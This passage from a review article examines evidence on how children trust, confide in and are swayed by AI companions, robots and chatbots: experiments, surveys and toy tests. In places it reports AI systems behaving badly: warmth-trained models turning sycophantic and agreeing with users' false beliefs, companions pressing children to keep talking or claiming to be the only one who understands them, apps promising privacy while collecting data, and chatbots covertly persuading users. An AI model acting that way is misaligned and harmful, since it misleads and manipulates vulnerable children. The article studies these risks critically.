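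Only about 35 young people preferred the transparent chatbot, so these comparisons rest on a small group. The study also measured everything at one time, and 58% of the sample had already used a companion app. Anxious teenagers may be drawn to friendly chatbots, friendly chatbots may make teenagers more anxious, or something else may cause both the anxiety and the preference.

Most of these young people preferred the chatbot that claimed to care about them, and those with the least support at home seemed somewhat more likely to prefer it. Whichever explanation is right, a companion that uses emotional appeals to keep its users talking would reach many teenagers who are already receptive to such appeals.

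### Warm chatbots that are wrong

A direct test of whether warmth affects belief would compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one that makes the same mistakes. Researchers have done this with adults but apparently not with children. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 adults six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a human right. A generative chatbot, either warm or neutral, gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants earned ten pence a question and could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

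When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on their prior opinion of chatbots. Some checked nearly everything, while others never saw a need to. The researchers suggest that warmth affected people mostly when they were unsure of the answer.

The same three researchers got a different result in a second experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They had 407 adults read about a flood barrier for an invented city. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve that budget. Participants then talked to a generative assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added greetings, praise such as "Great question",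 and emojis, and some versions also explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain assistant shifted people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, as did the personal explanations alone. An assistant with both was more persuasive than one with either alone, but no more persuasive than the plain version. Neither warmth nor the personal explanations had a detectable effect on the final decision. In every condition, most people who had approved the experts' budget changed their minds after talking to the assistant.

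Both results may be right. The quiz had correct answers that few people knew, so a friendly tone could sway someone who was close to guessing. In the flood experiment, people were weighing arguments, and praise and emojis may have made an assistant arguing against experts look less serious. Even the plain assistant changed most people's minds about the budget, so warmth could have added little.

Applying either result to children is an inference, and it is hard to know whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in them. Children know fewer answers than adults do and have fewer ways to check them, so they should more often be uncertain, which is when warmth seems to matter. But young children already accept most of what a lone informant tells them, so a friendly tone can't add much. If both points are right, warmth might affect belief most in children old enough to doubt a chatbot but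 too young to check its answers easily.

Treating praise and emojis in one conversation as similar to the warmth of a companion app is also an inference. An app that remembers a child's dog and her bad day at school combines warmth with personal detail, so the closest match among the flood assistants is the version that did both. That version was no more persuasive to adults than the plain one, but they had used it for only a few minutes and had no relationship with it to protect by agreeing.

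### Training a model to be warm

Warmth could also mislead children by changing what a chatbot tells them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested language models, without human users, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.

1. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies.
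2. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts the same.
3. They trained five existing models, including GPT-4o, on the warmer replies.
4. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 percentage points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. The researchers then added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, a wrong belief, or both. In one example, the user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The table shows how many more mistakes the warm models made than the originals.

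| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost some general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up a human habit from their training text. People often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone to be kind, so that text may link a kind tone with agreement.

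Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also increased errors in some cases, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

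*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that the drop in accuracy may come from the training conversations and not from the warm tone. It proposes comparing warm models with models trained on the same conversations in a neutral tone. The cold models count against this objection, because they were trained on the same conversations without a similar decline. But their direct, concise style might have improved accuracy and hidden damage done by the conversations, so neutral models would be a better comparison.

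The same paper tests whether a model can learn to be warm on some subjects and direct or professional on others, which might avoid the problem. This would be harder in a child's companion than in an office assistant, because a child can ask a factual question and confide a worry in the same sentence.

We can only infer that children would meet these errors in practice. The five models date from 2024, nobody trained them for children, and newer companions may run on models that handle warmth better. Ibrahim and colleagues note that messages combining a feeling, a false belief and a factual question may be rare in ordinary use. Such messages may be more common among children, who have more false beliefs than adults and may take them to a companion when upset.

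Suppose an eight-year-old tells her companion she is sad and thinks her hamster died because she forgot to say goodnight. A chatbot that gently agreed would be wrong and cruel. It could be both warm and accurate by telling her it wasn't her fault. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they leave open whether this would work. Their warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests, so a company relying only on those tests could miss the problem before selling the companion to children.

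## Experiments on obedience, conformity and secrets

A child may accept the name a robot gives an unfamiliar object and still refuse to break a rule when the robot suggests it. A few experiments have tested whether a machine can get children to give an answer they can see is wrong, open a forbidden box or pass on a secret. The machines were scripted or had a human operator, and most samples were small.

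### Three robots with the same wrong answer

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published an experiment in which students said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but each student answered after several people who secretly worked for Asch and sometimes all named the same wrong line. The students went along with them on 32% of those rounds. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues replaced the group with robots.

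The researchers tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England. Of these, 21 judged the lines alone and 22 sat at a table with three scripted Nao robots, which always answered first. All three robots gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. To add some pressure, the researchers programmed the robots to sometimes look at the child for a second and a half after answering.

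According to the University of Plymouth, children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots. The 75% appears to cover only the 12 rounds in which the robots were wrong, because the published statistics fit exactly 65 mistakes in 264 answers. In 48 of those 65 mistakes (74%), the child gave the same answer as the robots.

Some of these matches would have happened anyway, since a child who misjudges a line has only two wrong lines to choose from. If the children who worked alone split their mistakes evenly between the two, they chose each wrong line about 6.5% of the time. The children with robots picked the robots' wrong line 18% of the time and the other wrong line 6% of the time. So the robots added between one and two copied answers per child over the 12 rounds, but they don't seem to have made children careless in general.

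Sixty adults did the same task, 20 alone, 20 with three people and 20 with three robots. Those with people made more mistakes than those who were alone, and 83% of their mistakes copied the group. Those with robots did as well as those who were alone.

Age may not be the only reason for this contrast. The adults tested with robots had read that the research was about visual discrimination "in humans and robots", which gave them a reason to suspect the robots' eyesight. The children heard only that they were taking an "eye test". Adults don't always resist robots. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) cites an experiment in which adults tended to conform when a single Nao robot was present.

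Vollmer and colleagues did not test children alongside other children, because several pupils would have had to act convincingly. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* reports an earlier experiment that did, in which 85% of children aged three to five and 42% of those aged six to eight deferred to three classmates in Asch's task. These are percentages of children, while the Plymouth figures are percentages of answers, so comparing them can't show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do.

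Children who repeat a wrong answer may not believe it. The same paper describes an experiment in which four-year-olds conformed more when they spoke in front of others than when they pointed in private. In another, preschoolers repeated adults' wrong answer about which line was longest, but went by what they saw when they needed the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The children in Plymouth always answered aloud in front of the robots, so they may only have been agreeing in public. Public agreement would still matter wherever a spoken "yes" is enough, for example to buy something.

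Other children can also weaken a robot's influence. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 Italian pupils aged 9 to 14 played a miming game in groups of four, led by a scripted Nao robot on the teacher's desk. The robot performed two of the four actions oddly. For instance, it mimed flying by tilting like a glider instead of flapping. Pupils did these two actions in an unusual way 22% of the time before seeing the robot's version and 44% of the time afterwards.

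Ten of the groups had one pupil who usually moved first. The others copied the robot's odd gesture 71% of the time when that pupil did, and 25% of the time when that pupil didn't. This suggests that a robot's influence on a child depends partly on which other children are present, though the pattern could also arise because friends have similar tastes.

### A doll that approves of hitting

Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It’s OK*, tested 40 children aged four to ten with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. A researcher operated the doll from a phone. The experiment measured whether the doll could change what children said about right and wrong, and whether it could get them to break a rule.

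For the first, each child watched five short videos alone and said whether the behaviour in each was "OK" or "not OK". Two videos were about moral wrongs (teasing and hitting another child), and three were about conventions, such as not wearing a costume to daycare. Twelve children then played noughts and crosses with the doll and 14 with an adult. Both groups answered the questions again after hearing their partner call everything OK. The other 14 had no partner.

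Children with the doll changed more of their moral answers to "OK" than children without a partner (p = 0.033), but not reliably more of their answers about conventions (p = 0.142). Compared with the same group, children with the adult changed reliably more answers about conventions (p = 0.012), but not reliably more moral answers (p = 0.208).

The paper reports no direct comparison between the doll and the adult, so it doesn't show that a doll has more influence on children's moral judgements than an adult has. Each child also answered only two moral questions, and the researchers compared a partner with no partner six times. A common correction for six tests would require p-values below about 0.008, and only the adult's overall effect (p = 0.004) meets that. The evidence that the doll changed moral judgements is therefore tentative. Williams and colleagues also suggest that some children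 may have said "OK" to see what the doll would do.

To test rule-breaking, a researcher gave 31 of the children a box with a treat in it, asked them not to look inside, and left for five minutes. Once a minute the partner encouraged the child to look, starting with hints about a surprise and ending with "Look inside the box and let's see the treat."

| Partner | Children | Average wait before opening the box (maximum 5 minutes) |
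|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 min 53 s |
| Adult | 12 | 3 min 51 s |
| Doll | 8 | 4 min 58 s |

Eight children opened the box, six of them with the adult. The doll persuaded almost none of the children in its group, but that group had only eight children. Even if the doll could persuade one child in four, it would persuade no more than one in a group of eight about 37% of the time.

Several children treated the doll as a younger child who needed correcting. One told it, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," and moved the box out of its reach. The adult had been silly with the children and lost games on purpose, and nearly half of the children with the adult admitted by the end that they wanted to look. Williams and colleagues expect a toy to have more influence if it sounds like an adult or if the child has known it for longer. If they are right, a toddler-like doll's failure after one game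 is little reassurance about a companion that sounds knowledgeable and has talked to a child for months.

Children's stated trust in the Cayla doll wouldn't have predicted how they behaved with it. One child who rejected all of its answers and often scolded it said afterwards that it always told the truth. In the Lisbon spaceship game, the trust children reported also didn't match how often they followed the robot.

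### Telling a robot what you wouldn't tell a form

A machine can also get a child to reveal information, which may require social trust but doesn't require the child to believe anything. Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati tested this in a 2011 experiment that Williams and colleagues used as a model. A researcher told children aged four to six a secret and asked them not to share it. The children played follow-the-leader with a humanoid robot and with an adult, and during a break answered questions meant to draw the secret out. They were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed a similar amount of prompting.

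The study was preliminary, and the secret was the researcher's and inconsequential. The experiment shows that a robot can get young children to break a promise, but not that they would confide their own troubles to it.

In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022), Nida Itrat Abbasi and colleagues at Cambridge had 28 children aged 8 to 13 each spend 45 minutes with a Nao robot. The robot asked them about happy and sad memories and read out two standard questionnaires, one about mood and one about anxiety and depression. The children and their parents had already filled in the second questionnaire online.

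The children with the most signs of low mood gave more negative answers to the robot than on the questionnaire, while those with the fewest gave more positive ones. Some children also told the robot things they had not shared on the questionnaire or in person, according to Sarah Collins (2022) in the university's account of the study. The researchers concluded that the robot was the best of the three methods at identifying children with possible problems.

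The way the researchers grouped the children could have produced part of this result. They sorted the children by their answers to the mood questionnaire, which the robot gave in the same session as its other questionnaire. A child having a bad day would probably have been placed in the low-mood group and also answered the robot's other questionnaire more gloomily than the form she had filled in earlier. A child having a good day would have done the reverse. The robot's results would then look more extreme in both directions even if every child had been as frank with the robot as on the form.

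The form also always came first, so children had more time to think before they met the robot. No adult interviewer asked the same questions, so the study can't show that children would rather confide in a robot than in a person. In a UNICEF article, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, Firmino and Vosloo (2025) write that children in one study told a friendly-looking robot more about their mental health than they told an adult. If they mean the Cambridge study, they overstate its findings.

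Later studies had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions*, Abbasi, Laban and colleagues (2024) had 40 children aged 8 to 13 talk to a Nao robot over video calls in three sessions at least a week apart. The children's opinions of the robot held steady or improved, so novelty alone did not explain their interest. Girls thought more highly of it as a confidante than boys did. But *Robotising Psychometrics* (2024) found that when a robot read out the mood questionnaire, answers to "You cried a lot" didn't fit the pattern of the other answers. The paper suggests that children may find it easier to admit crying on a form than to something that seems like another person.

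In Collins's account, Abbasi suggests that children may see the robot as a confidante because they feel they "won't get into trouble" for sharing secrets with it. A robot that children feel safe with could help professionals find a child who is being bullied and is afraid to tell a teacher. In Cambridge, a parent and the researchers watched from the next room. The team wants such robots to support mental health professionals, not replace them.

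The same feeling of safety would help a company collect data. Firmino studied more than 100 AI companions and found that many apps promise completely private chats while collecting voice notes, location, health details and other sensitive information. Some companies admit to using what people share to train models or improve advertising. A child is right that a chatbot won't ground her, but the company may still keep the conversation. If it encourages her to believe that nobody else will ever see what she writes, and uses that belief to get her to say more, it is manipulating her.

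### A stranger who knows her mother's name

An AI companion that has been right about many things, or that knows a lot about a child, might more easily get her to do something unrelated. No experiment seems to have tested this with a machine, but *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to it with human strangers in a Chinese kindergarten.

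An assistant played with each child, then left to take a phone call. A minute later a stranger came in, joined the game and claimed to know the child's parents, giving either their real names or wrong ones. The stranger then said there was a gift in a car outside and invited the child to come and get it. The stranger was a woman for 60 children aged three to six and a man for another 60. The table gives the share who agreed to leave.

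| Age and stranger | Right names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4, woman | 69% | 57% |
| 3–4, man | 47% | 73% |
| 5–6, woman | 47% | 7% |
| 5–6, man | 27% | 7% |

Among the three- and four-year-olds, the names made no reliable difference, and more than half went with the stranger overall. The five- and six-year-olds were clearly more likely to leave with the woman after hearing the right names. The researchers say that accuracy mattered for both the man and the woman, but they report no significant effect for the man at either age. The older children's results do point the same way for both strangers, and when combined, 11 of 30 left after hearing the right names and 2 of 30 after hearing the wrong ones, a difference that chance would produce only about 1% of the time.

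So at five and six, a stranger's accuracy on one matter does seem to affect children's compliance on another, but the experiment can't show whether the right names increased compliance or the wrong names reduced it by exposing the stranger as a liar. A third group, whose stranger never mentioned the parents, would have distinguished the two. Knowing a mother's name also suggests that the stranger is a family friend, so it may affect trust differently from a record of naming objects correctly. Under the model of knowledge and intent described earlier, knowing the name should have little effect on trust, because someone who means harm can learn it too.

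The children were also in their own kindergarten and may have thought the stranger worked there. More of them might refuse in a park.

These results suggest that becoming more discerning does not protect children in every way. Five-year-olds were better than three-year-olds at rejecting a stranger who got things wrong, but this caution gave a well-informed stranger an advantage. An AI companion that remembers the names of a child's parents, friends and dog would easily pass the same test. It is not known whether children would take this as a sign of friendship, as they might with a person.

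### Chatbots that persuade

The experiment closest to testing a persuasive chatbot on young people used a robot head with a projected face. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 Swedish students, aged about 16 and a half on average, worked on a geometry problem with the robot. One of the two experimenters in the room secretly chose its lines from a script. The students had recently learned the relevant theorem, and all produced evidence for the right answer, that one angle was twice another. The robot then said the angle was four times as large and defended this with up to six arguments, such as "I think it looks like Y is four times as large as *a*."

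Three students gave in at once, 11 more gave in after a debate, and eight held out. These teenagers gave in to one robot far more often than the seven- to nine-year-olds in Plymouth gave in to three robots, but the tasks were very different. It is easy to see which line is longer, while a student who half remembers a theorem has reason to doubt herself when somebody argues with her. The study of teenagers had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have given in to a classmate or a written hint.

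Researchers have tested how well generative chatbots persuade adults. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots instructed to persuade steered many shoppers to sponsored products. More than half still chose one when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote sponsored products. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income for eight weeks shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

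Because the hidden chatbot had to keep its goal secret, it could argue only when the subject came up naturally. A toy that recommends its maker's other toys would not have this difficulty, because children already talk to it about toys. Adults may also resist persuasion better when they know exactly what a chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent made a chatbot less persuasive. Few six-year-olds could read or make sense of that disclosure, which quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

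Studies that do give children generative chatbots have mostly examined what children think of them. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), 76 children aged seven to nine designed AI versions of their own toys and then questioned them. When a toy's replies didn't match what they expected, they usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again. This is a good sign, but the children knew what the toys were supposed to say because they had designed them.

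There appear to be no published experiments with a comparison group in which a generative chatbot advertises to children, argues with them or urges them to do something. There also appear to be none that test whether a companion's sad goodbye keeps a child talking, or whether months of friendship make a child more likely to do what the companion asks.

Ethics is one reason for these gaps. Children can't give informed consent to being misled, so parents consent for them, and researchers have to keep the possible harm small and undo it afterwards. Vollmer and colleagues told the children that the robots had been trying to "trick" them. Mou and colleagues turned their experiment into a safety lesson the next day. Williams and colleagues thought it unethical to train a child to mislead another child, so they used an adult partner, which they admit weakened their study.

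These limits also explain why the experiments use tasks involving lines, boxes and other people's secrets. Researchers could ethically compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one when each recommends one of two equally good stickers. It would be unethical to let a companion encourage a lonely child to depend on it for a year and then measure what it could get her to do.

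## Surveys and observations of children using AI

Unlike the experiments, surveys cover months of ordinary use by thousands of children. But they record only what children say, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### How many children have an AI companion

Published estimates of the share of children who have used an AI companion range from 8% to 72%. The lowest comes from the eSafety Commissioner's online survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, conducted in February and March 2026. In that survey, 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% had used an AI companion. Children picked the apps they had used from a list, and the researchers classified each app by how its maker marketed it, so a child who confided in ChatGPT every night counted only as a user of an assistant.

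*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, gives the highest estimate of AI companion use. In April and May 2025, 72% said they had used an AI companion, and 52% said they did so at least a few times a month. The questionnaire described companions as "like digital friends or characters" and gave chatting about your day or your interests as an example. It also said that ChatGPT and Claude could count if people used them as companions, so the 72% could include teenagers who had talked to ChatGPT only once, about an interest such as football.

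*Children's Online Experiences* (2026), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that 11% of AI users aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Ofcom's summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), mistakenly gives 11% as the share of all children that age. Only 56% of children that age had used AI, so the share of all children is about 6%.

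All three surveys also measured something like friendship, which makes a fairer comparison. Robb and Mann found that 9% of all teenagers surveyed used or saw AI companions as a friend or best friend. In Australia, 17% of the children who had used AI had used it to hang out or chat about their interests, "a bit like a friend", which works out at 13% of all children surveyed.

| Survey | Headline figure | What the headline counts | AI as a friend, share of all children |
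|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, US, ages 13–17 | 72% | Any AI used as a companion, including ChatGPT | 9% |
| eSafety Commissioner, Australia, ages 10–17 | 8% | Apps marketed as companions | 13% |
| Ofcom, UK, ages 8–17 | 11% | AI users who had used AI as someone to talk to or a friend | 6% |

Australia had the lowest headline figure but the highest in the last column. Its question was also the broadest of the three, since chatting about your interests implies less closeness than having a best friend. Differences in wording therefore seem to explain most of the gap between 8% and 72%. Age can't explain it, because even among Australians aged 16 and 17, only 9% had used an app marketed as a companion.

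Counting only companion apps misses most of children's social use of AI. In Australia, about 22% of the children surveyed had used an AI assistant socially, for example to talk about their interests, role-play or flirt, and about 3% had used a companion that way. Social use was more common among children who had used companions (43%) than among those who had used assistants (28%), but far fewer children had used companions.

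The Australian figure for companions may also be too low, because the researchers recruited children through their parents and some children may have hidden their use. Only 43% of parents whose child reported using a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants.

### What children tell it

Of the Australian children who had used either kind of AI, 12% had told it something they had told nobody else, and 20% had given it photos of themselves or their friends. In the American survey, a third of companion users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. But 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent less.

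Children seldom confide in a chatbot straight away. Among Australian children who had discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, 9% had done so from the first use, 34% after a few uses and 35% after many. The eSafety Commissioner suggests that trust may build with familiarity. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if children trusted ChatGPT just as much on the first day and only occasionally had a problem to discuss.

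Some children described behaviour that looks like manipulation. Of those who had used AI, 8% said it had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% said it had suggested it was the only one who really understood them, and 4% said it had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it. The survey didn't collect the conversations, so these figures depend on how the children interpreted them. If a chatbot ends every reply with a question, one child might think it is trying to keep her talking while another thinks it is being polite.

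### How much they say they trust it

Robb and Mann asked teenagers how much they trusted information or advice from AI companions. Half answered "not at all" or "a little", which the researchers count as distrust. Another 27% answered "somewhat", and 23% answered "quite a bit" or "completely". Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were more likely than those aged 15 to 17 to give one of the last two answers (27% versus 20%).

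These figures include the 28% of teenagers who had never used a companion, perhaps because they distrusted them. The share of users who expressed distrust could therefore be anywhere from about 31%, if all non-users expressed it, to about 69%, if none did. So the survey shows that American teenagers as a whole are wary, but not whether those who use companions are.

British children seem more trusting. Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025, of whom 64% had used an AI chatbot. Among those users, 51% were confident that a chatbot's advice was true, 40% had no concerns about following it, and 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned.

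The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to. A girl who only asks a chatbot what to wear might trust it "a little", which counts as distrust in the American survey, yet she could truthfully say in the British one that she has no concerns about its advice. One 15-year-old told Internet Matters that she asks Replika, a companion app, how to do her hair for school. Having no concerns about that kind of advice isn't overtrust, so to identify overtrust, a survey would need questions about particular kinds of advice, such as how to lose weight quickly.

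Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 whether it was true or false that AI can distinguish true things from false ones. The researchers treated this as a test of knowledge and counted "false" as correct. Only 35% chose it, while 42% chose "true" and the rest didn't know. Children who said they knew a lot about how AI works did only slightly better, at 37%. But the statement is ambiguous. A child who has seen ChatGPT correct her factual mistakes has some reason to call it true, even if she knows that ChatGPT also makes mistakes.

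### Vulnerable children

Internet Matters calls a child vulnerable if she has special educational needs support, including a formal education, health and care plan, or a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. Half of the vulnerable children who used chatbots had no concerns about following the chatbots' advice, compared with 40% of all users. The 40% includes the vulnerable children. The published totals imply about 37% for the other users, a gap of around 13 percentage points. With about 133 vulnerable users in the sample, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

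Other differences were bigger. Among vulnerable users, 16% had talked to a chatbot because they wanted a friend, compared with 4% of other users, and 23% said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to, compared with 9%. But vulnerable children were a minority, so each group contained only about twenty users who had wanted a friend. A safeguard that protected only children with a diagnosis or a support plan would therefore miss about half of the children who used chatbots because they wanted a friend.

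The Australian survey found similar patterns. Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Of the AI users with such a condition, 39% had asked AI for advice about their mental health. Among teenagers who weren't heterosexual or were still working out their sexuality, 27% had used a companion, compared with 8% of heterosexual teenagers. They were also more likely to have told AI a secret (29% against 10%) and to report controlling behaviour from it (23% against 11%). The survey included only 96 of these teenagers, so their exact figures are uncertain.

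Greater exposure may explain the reports of controlling behaviour. A teenager who role-plays romance with a chatbot gives it more chances to say it is jealous. The eSafety Commissioner suggests that some of these teenagers may be looking for a connection they can't find offline. Those teenagers might confide in nobody if they didn't have a chatbot.

### Why the link with loneliness proves little

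Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. According to the report, AI use might cause loneliness, loneliness might lead children to use AI, or something else might cause both.

Age is one candidate for the third explanation, because older children use AI more and may also be lonelier. As an invented example, suppose that AI has no effect on loneliness, and that 25% of children aged 9 to 12 are lonely, 45% of those aged 13 to 15 and 60% of those aged 16 and 17. Given how often each age group in the survey used AI, about 43% of daily users would be lonely, compared with 36% of the least frequent users. Even this steep rise with age would explain only a third of the observed gap. The rest would need another explanation, such as bullying, illness, lonely children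 seeking out AI, or a real effect of AI.

The survey is also a poor guide to AI companions. Its definition of AI covers chatbots, search summaries, image generators and writing tools, but doesn't mention companion apps, so a child who reads Google's summaries every day counts as a daily user. When asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The share choosing a chatbot was 14% among children who often felt lonely. This suggests that lonely children are more drawn to chatbots, but it can't show what happens to them afterwards.

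The evidence of reliance also does not show whether using AI makes children depend on it. Of the daily users, 42% said that a month without AI would be hard, compared with 20% of all users. But people are more likely to use something daily if they would miss it, so this correlation would appear even if AI were not habit-forming. To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to follow the same children over time or randomly assign some of them to use AI less. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children, which will show trends in the population but not how individual children change.

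### Children playing with AI toys

Observational studies have included far fewer children than surveys have. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025, in which University of Washington researchers invited eight children aged six to eleven to two sessions with three plush toys made by the company Curio. The toys use generative AI to talk, remember conversations and adapt to the child.

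The children began by asking the toys their names and testing what they could do. They were delighted when one said its favourite number was seven, and disappointed that the toys didn't react to having their toes tickled. The toys often couldn't handle more complex questions, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean.

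The children seem to have turned against the toys because they were bad at conversation, not because they were manipulative, so this doesn't prove that children can look after themselves. A toy that understood them better might have met with less resistance. A child who calls a toy evil may also be joking, or may be treating it as somebody who deserves the insult, rather than seeing it as a mere machine. And the children were in a group, where making fun of a toy can be a game in itself, while a child alone with the toy at bedtime would have no audience.

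*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, Brookings Institution, 2026) describes one co-author's observation of two children, aged five and six, playing at home with an AI-enabled stuffed toy. The children named it Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed beside their other stuffed animals and kept coming back to it during the day. Days later, one of the children mentioned something Gremmy had taught her.

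When the battery ran down, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house. The toy really did need charging, so this wasn't manipulation, but it shows a young child acting on a toy's instruction without an adult's involvement. In the experiment with the Cayla doll, by contrast, an adult had told the children not to look in a box, and almost none of them opened it when the doll encouraged them to. A toy may have most influence over things that no adult has thought to forbid, such as the boy's search for a charger.

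Tucking a toy into bed is also weak evidence of attachment to AI, because children do the same with stuffed animals that can't talk. The girl's memory of what Gremmy taught her is stronger evidence, because a child has to make up anything she learns from an ordinary stuffed animal. But this is one family's experience, and nobody compared Gremmy with a silent toy.

Children also reported both annoyance and affection in the Australian survey, which covers older children and chatbots instead of toys. Of the children who had used AI, 26% said it had made them annoyed, frustrated or angry at least some of the time, and 45% said it had made them feel liked, valued or accepted. Many children have probably felt both. So a child may still grow fond of a toy after a bad first session, or lose interest in it within a month of a happy first day.

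### Whether sceptical children act sceptically

Children who say they doubt AI often use it anyway. A 14-year-old boy told Internet Matters that chatbots are sometimes inaccurate, but that "it doesn't change how I interact with it too much". Most of the Uppsala children knew that a chatbot could make mistakes, but the group still asked it many of their questions. Experiments with robots give even less reason to rely on what children say about their trust. In the Lisbon spaceship game, children who reported more trust in the robot followed fewer of its suggestions.

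Older teenagers in the American companion survey were less trusting than younger ones, yet older children turn to AI more. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 38% of those aged 16 and 17 would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork, compared with 14% of those aged 9 to 12. These findings may be consistent, because older pupils have harder homework, which their parents may not be able to help with.

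Scepticism could still affect whether children check a chatbot's answers. In the quiz experiment with adults, people's prior opinion of chatbots was the main influence on whether they checked the answers. If children are similar, a sceptical child might ask ChatGPT as often as a trusting one but check more of its answers. None of these surveys can test this, because none compared what children said about trust with a record of what they did.

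Ofcom came closest to testing children's trust in AI, but it tested their ability to recognise AI-generated content instead. Of the teenagers aged 13 to 17, 52% were confident that they could do this, but a quarter of the confident ones failed to identify the AI-generated image they were shown. Ofcom's summary doesn't give the failure rate for the others, so we can't tell whether the confident teenagers did any better. A similar test of trust would ask children how far they believe a chatbot, let them use one that makes occasional mistakes, and record which answers they check.

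## Tests of AI toys and companion apps

Consumer groups and researchers have bought AI toys, opened accounts on chatbot services and recorded the replies. They have found a robot that says it will be sad if its user leaves, toys that say they will always be there, and subscriptions that keep the conversation going. A product test can show what a toy is able to say, but not how often children hear it or how they respond.

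### Who tested what

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reports on unsafe toys before each Christmas. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with generative chatbots inside and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet. The group tested seven toys a year later, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises the results. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out between the two rounds, covers three toys.

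In an April 2026 study, Akshi Kumar of Goldsmiths, University of London, and Saurabh Raj Sangwan tested chatbots with messages that an unhappy child might send. Goldsmiths describes the study in *How do AI chatbots respond to children's emotional vulnerability?*

| Test | Products | Whether testers posed as children | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, November 2025 | Grok (a stuffed rocket), Kumma (a teddy bear), Miko 3 (a robot on wheels) | User age set to 5 on Grok and Miko 3; Kumma has no age setting | Examples, some from chats of up to an hour |
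| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Grem, Bondu, Miko 3 | Yes, with accounts aged 6 to 13 | Examples, and the share of replies judged unsuitable |
| PIRG's second round, November 2026 | Seven toys, including Kumma, Grok, an Alilo bunny and a GoLabs panda | Not given in Daily Voice's account | Examples |
| Goldsmiths, April 2026 | Several widely used chatbots, not named | Prompts a young person might use | Differences between chatbots, without figures |

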